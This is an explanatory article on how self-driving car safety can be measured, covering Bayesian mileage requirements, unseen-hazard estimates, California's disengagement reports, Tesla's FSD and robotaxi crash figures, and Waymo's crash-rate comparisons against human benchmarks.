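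To predict more, an observer needs to bring some other evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining it with the road record, but it requires a prior, which is a statement of how likely each possible death rate seemed beforehand. Nobody can honestly fill in the whole of such a statement. Zhao and colleagues ask the developer for only part of it, such as "we are 90% sure that our cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers". They then assume the least favorable prior that fits this statement, a method called conservative Bayesian inference. For a record with no deaths, the miles needed are

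$$n = \frac{1}{p - \varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

where

- $p$ is the death rate that the cars have to beat, here the human rate;
- $\varepsilon$ is the developer's own target, here a hundredth of $p$;
- $\theta$ is the developer's confidence, before any road testing, that the cars meet the target;
- $c$ is the confidence required in the end, here 95%.

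The least favorable assumption is that cars that miss the target are only just worse than human drivers, since that failure is the hardest to detect. Under this assumption, the developer needs 69 million miles with $\theta$ at 90% and 476 million with $\theta$ at 10%. At 50% it needs 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, so their result can be read as the distance needed by someone who starts out undecided.

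Planned evidence can therefore replace about three-quarters of the road miles. Scenario tests, a formal safety envelope and a well-argued safety case could all raise $\theta$. But the formula also gives zero miles for a developer who starts out 95% sure, so a critic should examine the source of $\theta$ more closely than the mileage. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar warning with the example of an observer who tests a system for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has even odds of running for a million. That conclusion is justified only if the observer already believed the odds were close to even before the test.

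Ideally, we would estimate $\theta$ from the share of systems passing a similar review that turned out to be as safe as the review concluded. Hardly anyone has collected this data. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their paper from two decades earlier and complained that the industry still didn't record how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. A company's own history is a weak substitute. Under a standard rule that they cite in the earlier paper, an observer who began with no opinion about the company's methods and then saw ten successes in ten attempts would give the next attempt only an 11 in 12 chance of success.

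A strong prior can also increase the number of miles required. Under the same assumptions that gave 69 million miles, a single death raises the requirement to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million for the plain test, which uses no prior. The developer had said it was 90% sure that the cars were extremely safe. The method allows for the possibility that "extremely safe" meant almost incapable of killing anyone, which a death all but rules out. The death therefore removes most of the original confidence, and the fleet has to drive many more miles to restore it.

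### Evidence from an older version

Zhao and colleagues also apply the method to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven its required 69 million clean miles. If the developer were certain that the new version was no worse, the new version would need no clean miles of its own. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The developer's 90% confidence in its safety target applied only to the old version, and it carries over only to the extent that the developer is certain the new version is no worse.

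Frequent updates look manageable if the developer is 99% sure that each one didn't make the car worse. The fleet that drives 24 million miles between updates would cover the 19 million needed a week before the next update. But the developer has to justify that confidence each time by rerunning its scenario tests and comparing the two versions in detail. Small doubts also add up over many updates. A developer who is 99% sure about each of 20 updates is only 82% sure that none of them made the car worse, assuming the doubts are independent.

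More miles from the old version don't always help, either. A very long clean record makes it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect, but it doesn't guarantee that the new version is safe. In the worst case the method allows, the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous. Beyond a certain point, each additional mile driven by the old version makes that case more likely.

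The same mathematics applies when the car stays the same and its surroundings change. Many assessors either count all the old evidence or discard it all, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticize in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. Their example is a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter total and 9% of the summer total, so an assessor might be 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. On their assumptions, 1,000 winter situations without a failure can replace only about 120 in summer, even though most people would consider this an easy transfer. Each additional winter situation adds less. The researchers have not yet extended this version of the method to updated software.

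### Hazards that haven't turned up yet

A death rate measured on the road reflects the hazards the cars met, but some of the remaining risk comes from hazards that no car in the fleet has met. A simple method that goes back to the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing can estimate how common those are. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies it to machine learning systems in general.

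Suppose engineers review 20 unusual events from a fleet's recordings and sort them by kind. (The numbers are invented.) Seven are objects that fell off trucks, five are loose dogs, three are flooded lanes and two are broken traffic lights. The other three are a horse-drawn carriage, a fallen power line and a man on stilts, each of which appears once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is

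$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of events}} = \frac{3}{20} = 15\%$$

This works because we can remove each of the 20 events in turn and check whether another of its kind remains among the other 19. One does for the dogs, and only the carriage, the power line and the man on stilts have no match. The removed event would therefore have been a surprise in three cases out of 20, and the next event from the road should be a surprise about as often.

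The estimate can be made without knowing how many kinds exist. In the earlier long-tail illustration, a fleet that had driven 10 billion miles would have recorded about 10,000 of the rarest events, and about 3,700 kinds would have appeared exactly once. Dividing 3,700 by 10,000 gives an estimate of 37%, which matches the true share of future rare events that would be new to the fleet.

The estimate depends on how finely engineers define a kind. If they separate loose dogs by day from loose dogs by night, more kinds will appear only once, and the estimate will rise. Pal and colleagues show this with wearable motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement gave 78, and the share of poorly covered situations rose. With still finer categories, about 95% of expected use fell into categories with fewer than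 five examples. The right level of detail for a car is the one at which the software's behavior changes, and engineers may not know what it is.

Even a good estimate of the unseen hazards may show that too many remain. If there are very many rare hazards, the share still unseen falls slowly as the car drives more miles, and *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* warns that finding enough of them before release may cost more than any developer can afford. This could be true even when all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is ready.

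The estimate, like a count of events that fit no known scenario, doesn't measure how dangerous the new hazards are. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each kind of hazard by its consequences, but the weight for a hazard nobody has seen is a guess. Suppose the cars in the example meet an unusual event every 1,000 miles. If 15% of those events are of a new kind, the cars will meet one about every 6,700 miles. If one in 10,000 of those encounters caused a death, the new hazards alone would cause 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than human drivers cause from all hazards combined.

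## What disengagements and supervised miles measure

All of these calculations require a count of the software's failures, but a human driver hides many of them by preventing crashes. Anyone judging the software from supervised driving must instead count takeovers, or count the crashes that still happened and estimate how many the driver prevented.

### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars in the state to report their disengagements to the DMV every year. The regulations defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately.

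Two honest companies could report very different numbers of disengagements, because each has to judge whether safety required a takeover. Suppose a car approaches a cyclist faster than the test driver likes, and she brakes. The car might have been about to slow down anyway, so the company has to decide afterwards whether to report her takeover. The rule's scope is also unclear, because the DMV later described it as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", which is broader than the definition.

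Driving easier routes also raises the number of miles per disengagement. Suppose (with invented figures) that a car needs a takeover every 500 miles downtown and every 10,000 miles on the freeway. A company that splits 20,000 test miles evenly between the two will report about 950 miles per disengagement. If it drives 18,000 of its 20,000 miles on the freeway the next year, it will report about 3,450 with the same software. Telling test drivers to wait longer before they step in would also raise the number, but it would make the tests more dangerous.

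The most recent reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The previous year's total was about 4.5 million. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the reports to criticize Nuro, a company preparing a robotaxi service with Uber. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro's software may have become worse, or the company may have started testing on harder streets, and the averages can't show which. The DMV warns against using the reports to compare companies, and comparing one company's results across two years is risky for the same reasons.

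The reports also left out most of the driving that people argue about. They excluded Level 2 systems, so they didn't count the miles driven by Tesla's customers. They also excluded cars operating under deployment permits, so a company could stop reporting disengagements for its public service.

### What California counts now

California dropped the disengagement reports in the rules it adopted in April 2026 because, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the software from driving reliably. Commenters had asked for this measure, partly to avoid reporting routine takeovers.

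The new measure removes a lot of noise, but it may also leave out some important events. For example, a car could head into a flooded underpass with every part working as designed, which is the kind of weakness ISO 21448 covers. If the driver took over, the company could reasonably decide that nothing had malfunctioned and leave the takeover out of its report.

Other parts of the new rules depend less on the company's judgment. Companies must report when a driverless car gets stuck, and they must report hard braking during testing. In the California DMV's February 2026 description of the rules, braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 m/s and decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. Instruments can record that without anyone deciding whether the braking was necessary. But the braking requirement applies only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, so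 a company wouldn't have to report a car braking hard for a child on a 25 mph street.

Companies must also report their miles, which makes it possible to calculate rates. If the reports show a problem, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, or the weather in which it operates, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

### Tesla's comparison

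Tesla's customers were exempt from California's reports, so most of the public evidence about their driving comes from Tesla. Electrek reported that in spring 2026 Tesla's safety page listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD (Supervised), compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. By November Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of the company.

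Tesla also compares FSD with people driving Teslas manually. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Safety Data*, published by a seller of car accessories, reproduces Tesla's North American figures for the twelve months to February 2026:

| Who was driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| FSD, with a person supervising | 5,300,676 |
| A person, in a Tesla with active safety features | 2,175,763 |
| A person, in an older Tesla without them | 855,132 |
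| The average US driver | 660,164 |

Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, crash about 3.3 times less often than the US average. Teslas driven by FSD with a human supervisor crash about 2.4 times less often than those manually driven Teslas, so most of the eightfold difference in the headline is not due to FSD.

The older Teslas have no active safety features and are about as old as the average American car, yet they do 1.3 times better than the US average. Safety software can't explain that difference. Tesla owners may be more careful drivers or use safer roads, or Tesla may count fewer of its crashes. *New Tesla FSD safety data*, by the safety researcher Koopman, raises the same problem with Tesla's November 2025 figures for non-highway driving.

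Tesla counts its own crashes differently from those in the US average. It defines a major collision as one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint goes off. For the US average, it uses a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. A car can need towing after a crash that didn't set off its airbags, so the US average includes crashes that Tesla would leave out of its own count. The federal data also has no highway breakdown comparable with Tesla's, so Tesla splits the US average using the pattern in its own manually driven cars.

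### Adjusting for the road

Tesla's comparison with its own manually driven cars avoids many of these problems, but FSD drives a larger share of its miles on highways, where crashes are rarest. Tesla's application to European regulators includes enough data to correct for this. From January to October 2025, FSD drove 63% of its North American miles on highways, compared with 46% for people driving Teslas with active safety features.

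Over all roads, FSD had one major collision per 5.0 million miles and the manual drivers had one per 2.0 million, a ratio of about 2.5. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the manual drivers, with its collision rate on each class of road unchanged, it would have had one per 3.8 million miles. That would lower the ratio to about 1.9, which is still a large difference and a fairer comparison than the headline figure.

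A change in the mix of roads can also make FSD look worse. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. If collision rates on and off the highway stayed at their 2025 levels, that change alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%, so a small decline in miles per collision needn't mean the software got worse.

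Some differences remain even on the same class of road:

- **The cars.** Tesla includes only cars with its Hardware 4 computer in the FSD group, while its description of the manual group has no such limit. The FSD cars are therefore probably newer on average.
- **The drivers.** People who pay for FSD may be older, richer or more careful than other Tesla owners.
- **The conditions.** Koopman cites reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, which is also hard for people to drive in. If so, the riskiest minutes of a trip count as manual driving.
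- **The time window.** Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the software was active in the previous five seconds. Suppose FSD enters the wrong lane, the driver takes over, and they crash eight seconds later while trying to get out. Tesla would count that as a manual crash, although it falls within the 30 seconds that NHTSA uses.
- **Missing crashes.** Tesla's cars report collisions automatically, but a very severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data.

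Koopman concludes that nothing useful follows from Tesla's safety page, and that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. This is a little harsh on the European data, which compares similar roads. Tesla also says that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, took part in a several-month audit of that data. The remaining factors might together explain a twofold difference, though that would be a lot. Even if they explained none of it, the comparison would show only that a person with FSD crashes less often than a person without it.

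### The driver who prevents the crash

Suppose, using invented figures, that once every 50,000 miles the software makes a mistake that would cause a major collision, and that the driver catches 99 out of 100 of these mistakes. Together they would have one major collision per 5 million miles, close to the rate Tesla reports. Without the driver, the same software would have major collisions 100 times as often.

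More generally, if drivers prevent a share $c$ of the collisions that the software would otherwise cause, then

$$\text{collision rate without the driver} = \frac{\text{recorded collision rate}}{1-c}$$

We can't calculate $c$ from the recorded rate alone. If software made a dangerous mistake every 500,000 miles and its drivers caught nine in ten, the record would be the same as in the example.

We can still calculate how much help from drivers would change the conclusion. On Tesla's figures of 5.3 million and 660,000 miles, if drivers prevent more than about 88% of collisions, the software alone would crash more often than the average US driver. If they prevent more than 59%, it would crash more often than people driving Teslas with active safety features. Neither share seems implausible for an attentive driver.

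This calculation assumes that every recorded collision began with a mistake by the software. Some happened because other drivers ran into Teslas, which a supervisor can seldom prevent. If half the recorded collisions were of this kind, removing a supervisor who catches 99 in 100 software mistakes would multiply the total by about 50 instead of 100.

The value of $c$ can also change over time. As software improves, drivers have less to do and may pay less attention. If the software made half as many dangerous mistakes but drivers caught only 97% of them instead of 99%, collisions under supervision would rise by half. Similarly, a drop in collisions could reflect more attentive drivers rather than better software.

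### How closely do drivers watch?

Tesla presents evidence that drivers stay alert. In North America, only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after the car warned the driver about inattention. On highways, the driver-monitoring system detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD and 1.34 without it. Tesla also tracked where its engineering drivers in Europe looked before more than 28,000 lane changes. Before moving right, 92% of drivers using FSD made at least one relevant check, such as looking in a mirror, compared with 81% of those driving manually. For moves to the left, the two groups' rates were almost the same.

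These results are some evidence that drivers don't stop watching altogether. But about 13 million lane changes (2.5% of 513 million) were made shortly after the car had warned an inattentive driver. Also, the drivers in the European study were employees trained for the job. Tesla says it found consistent results with untrained drivers on demonstration drives, but people probably behave better on a demonstration drive than on a routine commute.

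A glance in the mirror also doesn't show that the driver is ready to take over. Tesla's attention data comes almost entirely from moments when the software was driving well. In the invented example, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a dangerous mistake about once every four years. To prevent the collision, they would have to notice the mistake and react correctly within seconds, with almost no practice.

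Koopman adds that the monitoring is loose enough for FSD to stay on when drivers are inattentive, and he mentions many anecdotes of drunk people relying on it, though we can't tell from anecdotes how common this is. Drivers don't prevent every serious crash, since Tesla reported 236 crashes involving its driver-assistance software for July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*).

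### Replaying the takeovers

Supervised data can still be useful because a developer can simulate what would have happened at each takeover if the driver had not taken over. Waymo did this with takeovers by its test drivers in the road safety data it published in 2020. If a simulation ends in a collision, the developer counts it in the software's record.

This requires a full recording of the moments before the takeover, the same version of the software, and simulated road users who react as real people would. The developer also needs a fair sample of takeovers. If owners took over once every 100 miles, a fleet driving 29 million miles a day would produce 290,000 takeovers daily, far more than a team of engineers could review. The developer could replay a random selection, but replaying only the interesting ones would distort the estimate.

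A replay also can't include a drive where the software was never turned on. If an owner sees fog and leaves FSD off, there is no takeover to replay, and any mistakes the software would have made are missing from its record.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service allows a more direct check, because Tesla has operated it both with and without safety monitors in the cars. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with monitors. By mid-January 2026 the cars had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, or about once every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reported that two of the crashes caused minor injuries. Electrek pointed out when the fleet was smaller that nobody outside Tesla knew how many other crashes the monitors had prevented.

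Tesla started removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. Motorhead counts 24 crashes of driverless cars in federal data through September, over nearly 2 million miles, or about one every 83,000 miles. This is slightly better than the rate with monitors, but the monitors may still have prevented crashes. The driverless cars were running later software, possibly on different routes, and with so few crashes, chance alone could produce the difference.

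The July claim of "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles looks weaker given these reports. Motorhead counted three driverless crashes in each month from May to July, so at least six happened before Tesla's head of AI made the claim on July 22. They may all have been trivial, but Tesla didn't define "notable".

Tesla's driverless crashes per mile probably fell from August to September, unless late reports add more crashes to September. Motorhead also describes a surge in driverless crashes, to nine in August and six in September. But *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported that Tesla's driverless mileage passed 1 million only at the start of September. The six September crashes therefore happened over roughly a million miles, and the nine in August over perhaps half that distance.

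Many of these crashes are minor. One Tesla touched an SUV at 0.4 mph (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Another drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists this as a minor injury with hospitalization because one passenger said they had sought medical care.

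Human drivers rarely report a bump at walking speed to the police, so comparing all 24 crashes with the human rate would be unfair. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about four reported crashes in 2 million miles. If eight or more of the 24 were serious enough for a human driver to report, the robotaxis probably crashed more often than the national average, though a benchmark for Austin would be fairer.

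The mileage is also too low to show whether the driverless cars injure people more often than human drivers do. Human drivers would cause between one and two reported injuries over 2 million miles, and the driverless cars had at least one crash that sent someone to a hospital. Showing that the cars are no worse would take 3.9 million miles even if nobody were hurt.

Remote employees also sometimes drive these cars. Motorhead found five robotaxi crashes in which one was at the controls, three of them since January 22. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time of the crash. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that goes well produces no crash report, so this doesn't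 show that remote driving is dangerous. The crash count also leaves out any software failure in which a remote driver rescued the car without hitting anything.

Better evidence should come soon. Tesla now publishes a weekly robotaxi safety report that lists mileage separately for cars with no monitor aboard. In their best week up to late October, those cars drove 558,000 miles (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). At that pace, they would need about six weeks to drive 3.3 million miles, enough to demonstrate an 80% reduction in reported crashes if there is one. For the comparison to be valid, Tesla would have to count crashes the same way as the human benchmark and avoid major software changes in the meantime.

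## What driverless crash records show

Waymo's cars have driven more than a hundred times as many driverless miles as Tesla's. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 with no driver on board to catch the software's mistakes.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the first 56.7 million of these miles with human driving. Waymo has since applied the same methods to the rest.

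### Finding comparable human drivers

Companies have had to report even trivial contact involving a driverless car, but people often don't call the police after a small crash. Kusano and colleagues therefore compared only three categories of crash: those that caused any injury, those that set off an airbag, and those that caused a serious injury or death. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault and classified each by the worst injury to anyone involved, including people outside the Waymo car.

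The human benchmark uses police crash records and mileage estimates for the places where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo used, which excluded freeways, and is adjusted for where in each city Waymo drives. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two elsewhere. If residents do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving there, the adjusted benchmark is 4.8. A Waymo fleet with 2.8 injury crashes per million miles would match the city's average driver, but its crash rate would be 42% lower than the adjusted benchmark.

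The last adjustment is for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, about 32% of the total by a federal estimate. Dividing the police count by 0.68 corrects for them and raises the human injury crash rate by nearly half. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries are not corrected because there is no good estimate of how many of those crashes go unreported, so they probably understate human crashes a little.

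Police records also make it easy to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them crashed after 100. A Waymo car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done as well as either of them, but it would look twice as bad compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. The same correction makes Tesla's record look better, because over its nearly 2 million driverless miles, human drivers would be in six or seven reported crashes, rather than the four that a count of crashes suggests.

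### What Waymo reports

Over the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of all three kinds of crash than human drivers. Kusano and colleagues found the largest reduction in crashes between two vehicles at an intersection. The rate of these crashes was 96% lower for those with injuries (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% lower for those with airbag deployments (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly less frequent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

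The reductions have barely changed as the fleet has grown:

| Driverless miles | Serious injury or death | Airbag deployed | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million (through March 2026) | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 271 million (through June 2026) | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The first two rows come from Waymo (2026) and Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Understanding AI's earlier article *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes an 83% reduction in airbag crashes over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, where Waymo had 13 and human drivers would have had 78.

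Waymo also breaks down the latest injury crashes by type. These are the largest groups:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Side contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Careful driving does much more to keep a car from hitting others than to keep it from being hit from behind.

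The serious-injury result is impressive but depends on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone could not explain a gap that large, and the low end of a 95% interval is still a reduction of about 85%. But Waymo uses police reports to confirm serious injuries, and marks a case as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report in time. If five of the unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 86% instead of 95%.

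### An independent count

Waymo employees designed most of this research, and the company benefits from favorable results. Waymo responds that journals have peer-reviewed the methods and that anyone can reproduce the numbers, because it publishes its mileage and a list of the federal crash reports it used. This makes arithmetic errors easy to find, but a study with a different design is more useful for judging whether Waymo chose the right benchmark.

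*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) removes minor crashes from the robotaxi total rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. The three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which paid for the study. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, merged duplicates to get 977 incidents, and discarded those that weren't real crashes, weren't on public roads, or happened while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 and counted all of these.

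Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

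Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the descriptions leave room for error. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged too minor to report. If that share applied to driverless Waymo cars, about 49 such crashes would be missing from the count. Adding all of them would shrink the reduction from 68% to about 44%, still a large improvement.

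The study isn't fully independent of Waymo, because the company supplied the mileage and the crash descriptions. Two of its authors had also written a checklist for this kind of research with Waymo staff. But the study used a different method, and Waymo still did much better than human drivers.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so it doesn't need mileage data. Jang used a language model to classify the federal crash descriptions and compared 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, human drivers hit another vehicle as often as they were hit, while driverless cars hit another vehicle only about 12 times for every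 100 times they were hit.

These results fit the other studies, though the mix of crashes doesn't show how often the cars crash. Jang also found that company descriptions should be treated with caution. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model classified only seven of them that way from the descriptions. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result.

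### What insurers paid for

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims, which people make when they hold a vehicle's owner responsible for damage or injury. Waymo (2024) reports nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. These totals are 88% and 92% lower than the 78 and 26 claims expected from human drivers.

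Liability claims are a narrower measure than crash counts. If a speeding driver hits a stopped Waymo car, the crash enters Waymo's injury count but probably not its liability claims. Together, the two results suggest that Waymo's cars are in fewer crashes and are seldom to blame for the ones they are in. The study is less independent than Swiss Re's name might suggest, since three of its six authors also worked on Kusano and colleagues' paper. With only two injury claims, the true reduction in these claims could plausibly be as low as about 72%.

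The study also compares Waymo with human drivers in newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so having newer cars explains little of the difference.

### How much depends on the benchmark

The IIHS study's results differ most from Waymo's in San Francisco. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate there was 35% below the human rate, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Some of that gap comes from counting different crashes over different periods, but the two sources also give very different injury crash rates for human drivers. The table gives injury crashes per million miles. The last column shows the IIHS figures divided by 0.68, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

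| City | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | Human rate in the IIHS study | IIHS rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for almost all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high as Teoh and colleagues' benchmark. They used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is probably fairer, since dense streets have more crashes, but the size of its benchmark depends on a statistical adjustment that the company helped develop.

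This affects the claim that Waymo's cars have been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. San Francisco accounts for about 500 of those. With the uncorrected IIHS rates, the estimated number of crashes avoided in the four cities in the table would fall from about 790 to about 200.

But Waymo does better than human drivers on either benchmark. Its cars have 64% to 75% fewer injury crashes than the corrected IIHS rates in each of the four cities. Against the uncorrected rates, which are unfair to Waymo because they omit unreported human crashes, the reduction is still 47% to 63%. The 82% figure is much less certain than the conclusion that these cars injure people less often.

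All these benchmarks include drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Waymo's defense is that it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving that actually happens. It also compares its software with an attentive, sober driver before release, but nobody can calculate the crash rate of such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If they had half the average driver's rate of injury crashes, Waymo's reduction relative to them would be about 64%.

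Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. Waymo says no public data covers them across a wide range of outcomes, but *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) makes a limited comparison using Uber drivers in San Francisco. It found that self-driving cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles at that point, so the paper provides little evidence about Waymo's current fleet.

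### Cars with nobody inside

A robotaxi on its way to pick someone up has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate without improving the driving. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty.

Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. In Jang's data, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 44% of those in which the car had someone in it. If every Waymo car had carried a passenger and injury crashes had risen in the same proportion, Waymo's injury crash rate would have been about 1.04 per million miles instead of 0.67. That would still be 72% below Waymo's benchmark. Cars with passengers may drive at different times and on different streets, so this is a rough estimate.

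Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82%. This is a good argument. The airbag figure also needs no correction for unreported crashes and is based on about 80 crashes rather than three, so it is the most useful of Waymo's three headline results.

### Freeways, new cities and new software

The comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how well the software handles freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate result and plans to publish one when it has enough. Freeways are simpler in some ways, with no crosswalks or oncoming left turns, but a mistake at 65 mph leaves less time to recover.

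The data also comes from only five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August 2026, and in July it was preparing driverless operations in Denver, where winter driving will be a new test. It also has plans for London, Munich and Singapore.

Evidence about injury crashes can accumulate quickly in a new city. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reported a statistically significant 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan said the consistency across cities strengthened the conclusions, which is a reason to expect a good result in the next similar city. But the Atlanta miles provide almost no evidence about serious injuries. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes there, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.2 over that distance and had a 30% chance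 of having none.

Waymo's totals also combine every version of its software since the service began. Waymo replies that researchers studying safety technology often pool versions, and that most of its miles are recent. Almost 80% came after January 2025. But a bad update changes a large total slowly. If the injury rate had doubled during the latest 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Anyone using the record to check current software should look at each quarter separately.

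### Deaths and uncommon hazards

Waymo doesn't report a separate death rate, saying it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. If all three of Waymo's serious crashes had been fatal, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance, since a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time.

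Waymo offers indirect evidence that its cars will also prevent deaths. The cars don't speed, and they have no human driver who could be drunk or distracted. In simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This makes a lower death rate likely, but the conclusion depends on the simulations being realistic.

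A fleet with a low average injury rate can still have a specific defect. Waymo had to recall software during the same years that its injury rate stayed far below that of human drivers. The record shows that, averaged across the software versions Waymo has used, its cars have had a much lower risk of injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets in these cities. It can't show that every version was equally safe or that the cars handle each uncommon hazard well.

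### Companies without mileage

Outsiders can't do the same analysis for most of Waymo's competitors, because the federal crash reports don't include mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes by Cruise that were serious enough to report, compared with Waymo's 64, but those counts don't show which company crashed more often per mile.

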